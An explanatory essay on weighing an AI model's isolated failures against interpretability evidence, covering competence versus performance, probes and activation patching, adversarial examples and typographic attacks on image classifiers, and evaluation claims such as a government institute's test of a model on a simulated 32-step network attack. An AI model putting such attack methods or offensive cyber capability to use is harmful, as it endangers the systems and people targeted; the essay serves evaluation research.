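# How to weigh isolated failures against rich internal structure when judging what an AI model can do

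## Failures, internal structure and what "competence" means

Large language models now solve research problems in mathematics but still get some elementary questions wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, and the Fields medallist Gowers (2026) wrote of one, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that he had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. Three months later, in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked eighteen models questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models averaged only 85.8 percent when the scoring required consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants.

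Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such questions because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. Counting more right and wrong answers will not always settle this, since a wrong answer has many possible causes. But a language model is a neural network, so researchers can also record and alter the numbers inside it, and they sometimes find an orderly representation of the subject the model just got wrong. Methods for weighing the wrong answer against that internal structure come partly from machine learning and partly from linguistics and psychology, where researchers faced a version of this problem when studying people.

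### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion, perhaps while tired or lost in a long sentence. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" makes an agreement error but will usually correct it on hearing it back. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that linguists in Chomsky's tradition attribute such slips to limits of memory and attention and draw no conclusion from them about the speaker's grammar.

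Psychologists applied the distinction between competence and performance well beyond language. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate it in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* with two students. One knows the material but panics in the exam and fails, while the other knows nothing and passes by cheating, so a teacher who saw only their marks would misjudge both.

To avoid a dispute about whether machines know anything, Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence without the word "know". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In what follows, competence means the knowledge or mechanism inside a system that would let it succeed at a task under suitable conditions, and performance means what the system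 does on a given occasion. The word "would" is important here, and philosophers spell it out as a conditional about what happens when the system tries.

Critics of language models have mostly used the distinction between performance and competence to question good results. When a model scores well on a test, they point out, often rightly, that the questions may have been in its training data. Millière and Rathkopf object that bad results seldom get the same scrutiny, although a model, like a person, can fail for reasons unrelated to the competence being tested. They call such a reason an auxiliary factor; an awkward answer format is one example. The psychologist Chaz Firestone had already argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines are fair only if they respect the distinction.

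If a defender can blame every failure on circumstances, no failure will ever count against the model. Millière and Buckner report the same complaint about linguistics. Critics there say that appeals to limited memory or attention need evidence of their own and rarely get it, and some cognitive scientists doubt that there is such a clean gap between competence and performance. The complaint seems fair, so anyone who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor should name the factor, remove it, and see whether the failure goes away.

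### What researchers look for inside a network

A neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers each layer computes for a particular input are called its activations. Engineers choose the training method, but not what the network learns from it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a network has learned by studying its internal workings.

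The basic unit in this field is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, typically as a direction in its activation space. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence for it. The feature became active for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general could do the same, so the Anthropic researchers also checked the reverse and found that the feature was most active only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

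A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations. The researcher records the activations at one layer for many inputs where the quantity is known, trains the classifier on most of these records and tests it on the rest. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use a story from child psychology in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while Maxi is away. A probe could test whether the activations encode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. If they do, the model at least encodes the difference that the right answer depends on.

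But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to an apparatus that reads the ripples on a pond after someone has thrown in block letters. A good enough apparatus could recover the word, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. A powerful enough probe may also learn to work out the answer by itself, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile a large catalogue of the information present in language networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still urges care about what to conclude from the presence of such information.

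To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to make a causal intervention, which means changing an internal activation and checking whether the output changes as the proposed interpretation predicts. Ablation, the crudest kind, switches a component off. Activation patching is more exact, and Millière and Buckner describe it as three runs. The researcher first gives the model "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. In the second run, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". The third run repeats the German prompt but replaces one component's activations with those stored from the French run. If the answer is now "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer. A third technique, steering, turns a feature up or down. When researchers at Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten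 times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

These tests allow a stricter use of the word "representation", which machine-learning papers apply to almost anything between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state R to represent some feature z of the world or of the text:

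- R carries information about z. In mathematical terms the mutual information I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z) is greater than zero, where H(R) is the average surprise at the value of R and H(R|z) is the surprise that remains once z is known.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour towards z that holds up under small changes of circumstance.
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

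Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which represents the streets for someone who can navigate by it but would not for someone who could use it only to mop up spilled milk. A probe by itself tests only the condition on information. Testing the other conditions requires interventions and observing behaviour across a range of situations.

Features do little on their own. A circuit is a chain of operations that turns some features into others, carrying out a recognisable step of a computation. Even very small language models form a circuit that finds an earlier match for the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Finding a circuit is slow and requires access to a model's weights, so this evidence comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks, as van Duijn and colleagues note. The exceptions are developers' studies of their own large models, which outsiders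 can seldom repeat.

### Two opposed inferences

People in machine learning have long argued that a system lacks an ability because it failed at a task. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) trace this reasoning to the debate over image classifiers, which mislabel pictures after changes too small for people to see. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2015 that such classifiers had built a "Potemkin village" instead of learning the true concepts. In 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the same failures in calling deep learning superficial.

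In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the best current reason for taking failures seriously. In people, one skill predicts related skills. Someone who can solve a word problem can solve it again when the wording changes, but this often isn't true of language models. Mitchell cites a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever the size of the fruit, yet in 2025 every model the team tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. A system with a general method for such problems ought to ignore the remark, whereas one that matches phrases to operations might subtract the 5. The result therefore favours the view that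 the models match phrases. A single wrong answer could not support that conclusion, but this study can because the researchers made a change that should affect only one kind of system and tested it on many problems.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that every intelligent system has blind spots. Optical illusions fool people, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. The reply works as a defence of general intelligence, but it is a weaker defence of the particular ability in dispute, because someone fooled by an illusion of length cannot compare those two lines by eye, however intelligent they are. Whether a failure matters therefore depends on how much someone claimed the model could do.

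Some people are more impressed by a model's internal structure than by its errors, and they infer from the structure that the model has the ability. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model". In 2025 he also said that these models generalise dramatically worse than people do, so the two camps are not neatly divided. Beckmann and Queloz make a more careful case for the inference. They begin with a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block about a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine would understand nothing even if its behaviour were faultless, so the difference between understanding and imitation must lie in how a system arrives at its answers, which interpretability can examine.

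They also point to grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall when this happens, as if a compact rule had replaced a long list of memorised answers. If a model contains such a rule, it still contains it after giving one wrong answer.

Even if a model contains the rule, the rule may not have produced a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz note that the better mechanisms coexist with shallow heuristics inside the same model. Yetman's map illustrates another gap, between having a structure and using it correctly. Someone who has the map but holds it with north pointing south will quite consistently go the wrong way.

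*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) refutes the general principle that a system which has the relevant information will succeed. Jagged competence is Tsiokos's term for low average error alongside failures on particular inputs. The experiments trained small networks on a game in which each board yields five sums, only one of which matters for predicting what comes next. A probe could read that sum from the activations with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, and the other four with only 5 to 10 percent. The networks still misjudged some boards, mainly those where the sum was close to a cutoff. When Tsiokos supplied all five sums exactly, as extra inputs, some failures remained, and their number depended on the form in which the sums were given. The networks were tiny and the game was made up, so the figures do not carry over to a large language model.

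Each inference leads to a familiar error when taken too far. Crediting a model too readily is anthropomorphism. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) recalls the standard cautionary example, Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for audiences in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out sums with a hoof, but he was responding to small movements that questioners unknowingly made when the count reached the right number. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. Millière and Rathkopf warn that they may decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does, and then read a human thought into it.

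The primatologist Frans de Waal used the term anthropodenial for the opposite of anthropomorphism, which is refusing to see a capacity in an animal because the animal is not human. Millière and Rathkopf call the counterpart for machines anthropocentric bias. One form of it overlooks auxiliary factors, which can make a model fail at a task even though it has the underlying ability. Another dismisses a method because it is unlike ours, for example by denying that a network with a general procedure for addition can add because it doesn't carry the one. Overestimating a model leads people to rely on it for work it will do badly, while underestimating it may lead them to call it harmless when a better prompt would have revealed a dangerous ability.

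Failures and internal structure are both indirect evidence of competence. Competence concerns what a system would do across a range of conditions, most of which never arise. A test records what the system did on some occasions, and an intervention shows what one component contributes on the inputs the experimenter tried. An evaluator who applies the lessons of the dispute over image classifiers will therefore state the exact claim, measure how isolated the failure is, and find its cause. The evaluator will next test whether the model uses the internal structure and how much of the task that structure covers, then combine the results before relying on them in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

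## Image classifiers: the first dispute of this kind

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus", and a confidence score. Most of the classifiers in this dispute were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect local patterns and combine them over many layers. Their developers trained them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. In 2015 a network of this kind made fewer mistakes on ImageNet than a human tester.

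Many researchers explained this success by supposing that the networks recognise objects by shape. On this account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Between 2013 and 2020, several groups found failures that the account did not predict, while a group at OpenAI found internal circuits that fitted it well. Both sides often worked on the same few networks, and researchers have since had years to test their conclusions.

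### Three kinds of failure

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. For a picture x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r with the smallest size ‖r‖₂ (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel stays within its permitted range. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to l, and adjusted the weighting until the label flipped. This worked for every picture on every network they studied. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although people could barely tell them from the originals, which it had labelled correctly. Szegedy's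 group called such inputs adversarial examples.

The networks tolerated random noise far better than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, they still labeled 51 percent correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size left no labels correct. Changes computed against one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into halves and trained a separate network on each. When they computed changes against one network and scaled them up somewhat, the other network mislabeled 43 percent of the altered digits. Random noise of the same size caused under 3 percent errors.

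Part of the explanation is that a small difference between two inputs can grow as it passes through the network. If layer k can enlarge the difference by at most a factor L_k, a network of K layers can enlarge it by at most L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K. The bounds that Szegedy's group calculated for AlexNet's eight main layers lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. A low product would have ruled out damaging changes. This one allows them but does not prove that they exist. The group was puzzled that a network with this weakness could do so well on new photographs. They suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every picture, much as there is a rational number close to every real one. Goodfellow and colleagues went further in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the paper with the remark about a Potemkin village.

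Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from meaningless images instead of photographs. Their program mutated the images at random and kept any mutant that raised the network's confidence in some class. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the resulting patterned images was 88 percent, about the same as for real photographs, though people could not have named the objects. The patterns included some features of their classes, such as the orange of a starfish and the blue of water for "starfish", and red stitching on white for "baseball". Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. A network that represented whole objects ought to become less confident when a picture contains far too many of one part, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend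 to learn small and middle-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

They also suggested that this happens because a classifier of this type estimates p(y|X), the probability of a label y given a picture X, but not p(X), the probability of meeting such a picture at all. Training only requires it to divide the space of possible images among its labels, and most of that space contains nothing like a photograph. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region but far from any picture of a starfish. A model that also estimated p(X) could lower its confidence when an image was improbable.

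In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported the failure that most directly challenged the shape account. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. To keep the test fair, they used only pictures that all four of their networks had labelled correctly. People saw each of the 1,280 images for a fraction of a second and picked one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 17.2 percent for the network VGG-16 and 42.9 percent for AlexNet.

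ImageNet was partly responsible for the networks' reliance on texture. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show much of an object's shape, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9 percent for an unrestricted network. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that if texture is nearly enough to do well in training, a network may learn little else.

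### Curves, dog heads and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from internal structure rather than failures. They spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from Google, and the weights that connect them. In an early layer they found a family of curve detectors, each responding to curves in one orientation. Together, the detectors cover all orientations.

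The evidence for these detectors is unusually varied. Olah's group generated images to excite a detector as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. The ImageNet photographs that excited it most contained curves in the expected orientation. When the researchers rotated those photographs, the detector became less active and the next one in the family became more active. They could also see from the weights how a curve detector works. It receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors at each point along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Finally, they wrote weights by hand based on this explanation, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original.

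Higher in the network, Olah and colleagues found a circuit for dog heads that runs through four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron combines the two and responds to a head facing either way. They were somewhat surprised that training had produced such an orderly circuit, because detecting fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement would have been simpler. They also found a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, however, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suspected that it lets the network fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

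From this they concluded that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction in activation space, has a meaning people can understand. They were partly arguing against the belief, common at the time, that networks detect only texture. They conceded that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They could not rule out rare cases in which the curve detectors respond to something else, and they had only anecdotal evidence that the same circuits form in other networks. They added that a claim about a circuit is much narrower than a claim about how the whole network behaves.

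That last concession matters because InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, one of the four networks in the texture experiment. When shape and texture conflicted, GoogLeNet went by shape in only 31.2 percent of the relevant answers, so a network design with working curve detectors still followed texture more than two-thirds of the time. These findings are compatible because curve detectors supply evidence about shape, and later layers determine how much that evidence counts. Someone who knew only about the circuits would probably have expected the answer "cat" for the cat in elephant skin, and would usually have been wrong, while someone who knew only the texture result might have wrongly denied that the network represents shape at all.

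### Firestone's rules for a fair comparison

By 2020 there were enough studies of this kind to ask which differences between people and networks were fundamental. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed the method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they understand gravity and just have poor control of their hands. Fair testing can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who used sign language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

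Firestone proposed three rules for machines, each taken from an existing study. The first is to give machines the limits that humans have. Some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so a person's failure to react to them is not evidence of how human vision processes images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) put a model of the retina, which blurs the outer part of the picture as the eye does, in front of ten networks. They then computed changes that would mislead all ten and showed 38 people the altered images, each for about 65 milliseconds.

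People made more mistakes on these pictures than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes than when the same pattern of changes was applied upside down, so lower image quality did not fully explain the effect. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. When the clean picture had been changed to push the networks towards "dog", people chose "dog" more often than chance would predict.

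People with unlimited time generally gave the right label. The changes were also large enough to see, altering individual pixels by about an eighth of the brightness range, and by slightly more in the test with two wrong answers. The experiment therefore does not show that the nearly invisible changes of 2013 affect people, but it does refute the assumption that people are unaffected by whatever misleads a network. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether feedback connections in the brain make people more robust, or whether people are vulnerable to other changes that attacks on these networks cannot find. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that subtler changes also influence people.

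Firestone's second rule is the reverse, to limit humans like machines. AlexNet has to give every image one of its 1,000 labels, so it can't answer "a grey pattern that looks a bit like a crossword". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) limited people in a similar way. They showed 200 people 48 of the meaningless images from the earlier experiment by Nguyen's group, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. When people could choose from all 48 labels and were simply asked "What is this?", 90 percent of them still agreed with the network more often than chance.

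With 48 labels, though, chance agreement is about 2 percent, so a person can do much better than chance and still disagree with the network about most of the images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images and the design of the test. They found no agreement for images from some well-known methods. Forced labels therefore explain part of the strangeness of some images, but the claim that people can generally decipher adversarial images looks too strong.

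In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers and a larger group extended the criticism in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Researchers had been ranking networks as models of human vision by how well they predicted people's responses to natural images. Bowers's group objected that researchers can't tell from a high score which features produced the match, and that the networks do badly in controlled experiments that vary one property at a time. In one of the replies, Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, so a failed experiment refutes only the network tested, and researchers can change the architecture or the training and test again. Both points can be right, since the experiments were on existing networks and the reply is about what later ones might do.

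The third rule is to align the task, which can mean giving people and machines different materials. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cut photographs down to the smallest crops that people could still recognise, then trimmed them a little more. Human accuracy fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, but machine accuracy fell by only 0.14. Ullman's group concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. Christina Funke and colleagues, in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), instead found the smallest crops that a network could recognise, and its accuracy dropped just as sharply when these were trimmed. People and networks still depended on different parts of the picture, but Firestone considers this a shallower difference than the one Ullman's group had proposed.

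Firestone treats texture bias in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the network ResNet-50 on these pictures. Its share of shape-based answers rose from 22 to 81 percent. It was also more accurate under most kinds of noise and distortion, none of which had appeared in its training, although it did worse on blurred pictures. Firestone infers that such networks could have classified by shape all along, but their training hadn't required it.

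This conflates what the architecture can learn with what the original network could already do. The experiment shows only the former, because retraining changes the weights. When tested on the repainted pictures, the original ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five guesses only 16.4 percent of the time. That network lacked the ability to classify by shape alone, at least on pictures of this sort.

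### Same or different?

One difference between people and networks remained after applying all of Firestone's rules. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, from 2011, has 23 problems about simple line drawings, such as whether one shape encloses another. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained nine convolutional networks on them. The networks easily solved many of the problems but stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. People need about six examples to learn one of these same-or-different problems, but the best network was not reliably above chance on it after a million.

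Firestone considered possible excuses for the networks' failure. Kim's group had ruled out sharper eyesight as the reason people do better. People and machines chose between the same two answers, and nobody had tailored the drawings to human vision. Ducklings and insects manage similar tasks. Firestone concluded that these networks resembled Nim, though a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) attributes what success the networks had to rote memorisation.

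Later work weakened the conclusion about architecture. In 2022 Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that networks could learn the task on one family of drawings but did much worse on another. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) used networks already trained on large image collections. After further training on the task, these networks correctly judged unfamiliar objects of the same kind. Some transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, were also almost perfect on objects quite unlike those in that training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so it can learn a new one quickly. Kim's nine networks still lacked the ability, but the further claim that feedforward networks are fundamentally unable to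 learn such relations well did not last.

### Useful features that also cause failures

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave the best answer to Szegedy's puzzle of how a network can be so accurate and yet so easy to mislead. They changed pictures slightly so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network only on these pictures, with the wrong labels. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the first network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat" for training. Nearly every label looks wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs. The tiny changes must therefore have carried information that also helps identify real cats.

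Ilyas's group called such information non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label in natural pictures but that a very small change can reverse. In a second experiment, which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes, they removed these features from the training pictures. Networks trained on what remained were harder to mislead but less accurate on natural images. Non-robust features also explain why one network's adversarial examples mislead another, since both networks learn the same predictive patterns. This explanation does not cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that barely transfer to other networks and seem to be plain defects, but only by searching for them on purpose.

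Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that if a feature is real and predictive, and people miss it only because their eyesight is too coarse, it is not obvious that a network makes a mistake by using it. This is a good reply to the charge that the networks learned nothing real. But, as Buckner acknowledges, relying on such features can still be dangerous, for example when a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone has put a sticker on it.

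In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found errors that they could trace to a mechanism inside CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character and to the written word "spider". Such neurons, which Goh's group called multimodal, look like strong evidence that a model has a concept and not just a texture. But when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they drew dollar signs over a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank, because a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs. These typographic attacks, as the researchers called them, exploit the neurons' response to writing, which is also part of what makes the neurons so general.

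### Which failures lasted

Texture bias has proved the easiest to reduce. The repainted pictures helped, and so did scale. In 2023 Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion parameters, went by shape in 87 percent of cases, not far below people. Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce the bias in smaller convolutional networks, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

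Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for meaningless images and retrained their networks, with mixed results. For the ImageNet network, median confidence in newly bred images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but the digit network was as easy to mislead after 15 rounds of retraining as before. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the new class, so it had learned to detect the generator's style, and its improvement was narrower than the drop in confidence suggests.

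Adversarial examples remain a problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) appeared thirteen years after they were first reported. The best general defence is to train on them, which usually reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat.

The failures were thus good evidence about the particular networks that failed. Those networks did rely on texture, and Kim's could not tell same from different. The failures were poor evidence for critics' broader claims about everything the architecture could learn, or that a network had no relevant concepts at all. People who reasoned from internal structure were right about what the networks contained, but poor at predicting the networks' answers when an image's shape and texture conflicted, or when an apple had a label naming something else.

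## State which claim is being judged

AlexNet labelled most photographs correctly, but tiny changes to the images could make it mislabel nearly all of them. These findings conflict only if someone has claimed that AlexNet labels every picture correctly. Much of the dispute over image classifiers was between people who had broader and narrower claims in mind.

Evaluators of language models face the same problem. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, how an Anthropic model did on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack runs from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

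### One result, three verdicts

An existence claim is the claim that a model can do something at least once under some conditions. The three successes prove it here. The seven failures don't affect it, and more failures wouldn't either. The institute accordingly concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it network access.

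A typical-case claim is that a model succeeds at a stated rate over a stated distribution of inputs. Every run now counts, whether it fails or succeeds. Three successes in ten runs suggest a rate of 30 percent, but with so few runs the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 7 to 65 percent. It would be rash to say that the model usually completes this attack, though the ten runs do not rule it out.

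A worst-case claim covers every case in a stated set. The first failed run would have disproved a claim that the model completes the attack every time, and later successes could not have changed that.

The AI Security Institute was just as careful about a test that the model never passed. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the institute did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This shows how quickly a claim that a model cannot do something may go out of date, though it does not prove that the April version could have completed the test, because the two versions have different weights.

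The May report also has a good example of a fully stated typical-case claim. The AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in the institute's own setup with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the institute's test set. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Leaving out the token limit or the test set would change the claim. The institute chose a low limit so that it could compare models over time, and it warns that this understates what they can do.

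A single success can also settle a theoretical argument. On a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, language models never get beyond surface statistics, such as which words occur together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by describing invented languages to five older models in plain English, with no examples of correct output. The hardest language had about 17 rules, and a correct translation shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers ran each model 50 times on each task. Qwen with reasoning mode on occasionally matched an answer key exactly, while two other models had a median similarity of zero to the correct answer on the hardest language.

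Zimmerman and colleagues do not treat the poor results as a problem, since the strong parrot view rules out even occasional success. That reasoning is sound as long as the success is genuine, but a model that had seen the answer in training would also have produced it. They therefore searched eight training collections for 19 strings from the tasks and found no relevant match, so memorisation is unlikely, though they can't exclude it.

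### Two meanings of "worst case"

The meaning of "worst case" depends on whether the model's failure or its success would do harm. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions worries about the input on which it fails. For someone judging whether a model could attack a power company, the concern is a prompt, tool or extra training that lets it succeed. Using such means to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and the worst case for a dangerous capability is the most effective elicitation that anyone could feasibly carry out.

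| Claim | Effect of one success | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it at least once | Proves the claim | None |
| The model does it at a stated rate | Raises the estimate a little | Lowers the estimate a little |
| The model does it on every input in a set | Checks one more input | Refutes the claim |
| No feasible elicitation gets the model to do it | Refutes the claim | Checks one more attempt |

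The claim in the last row is hard to support because it denies an existence claim. An evaluator's failed attempts support it only if the evaluator tried about as hard as an attacker would. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so its seven failures may reflect that limit more than the model's ability. A safety argument based on a model's inability therefore needs different evidence from an argument that the model is reliable.

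### What a model would do if it "tried"

Having a capability is different from having succeeded once. According to an old philosophical proposal called the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something exactly when they would do it if they tried. The idea appears in a 1748 remark by David Hume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt it to language models. On their definition, a model is able to do X if and only if there are background conditions under which, across questions that call for X, it reliably succeeds at X when being directed at X is the best explanation of its output.

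The definition requires a model to succeed on typical questions under at least one set of conditions. A model that fails under one prompt may still have the capability, because another prompt may work. If it fails on most questions under every prompt, even when it tries, it lacks the capability.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives every possible next token a score. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the way the software splits text into tokens, the procedure for picking a token from the scores, and any content filter. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where someone is sorting Ming vases from forgeries. Poor light may spoil the sorter's results without affecting their skill. Likewise, a perfect content filter would leave the model's general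 ability intact, although the filtered product could not use it.

The definition requires reliability so that lucky successes don't count as capabilities. An imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, could by luck produce any answer that a real model gives. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, and it would be odd to call that a capability. Requiring reliability also answers a standard objection to the conditional analysis, in which a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. One miss shows that the golfer is not perfect, but the definition doesn't require perfection. The reliability required varies with the capability, and for something like hate speech a single case may be cause for concern.

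Philosophers still disagree about whether a fluke success shows ability. Anthony Kenny denies that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime has the ability to hit it. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that succeeding at something entails being able to do it. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, distinguishes control over the outcome, which tells skill from luck, from being able to act in many different circumstances. An evaluator need not settle the dispute, but should not conclude from one success that a model has a skill without evidence of control.

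In Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model is "trying" to add if its output changes when the sum changes and stays the same when only the wording does. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions, and a model can try to add and still get the sum wrong. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. An evaluator can detect this by changing 23 to 24, because a model that is adding will change its answer, while one that is repeating the user's number will not. If the user had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might also have answered 57, but replacing "+" with "plus" might then have changed its answer even though the sum was the same.

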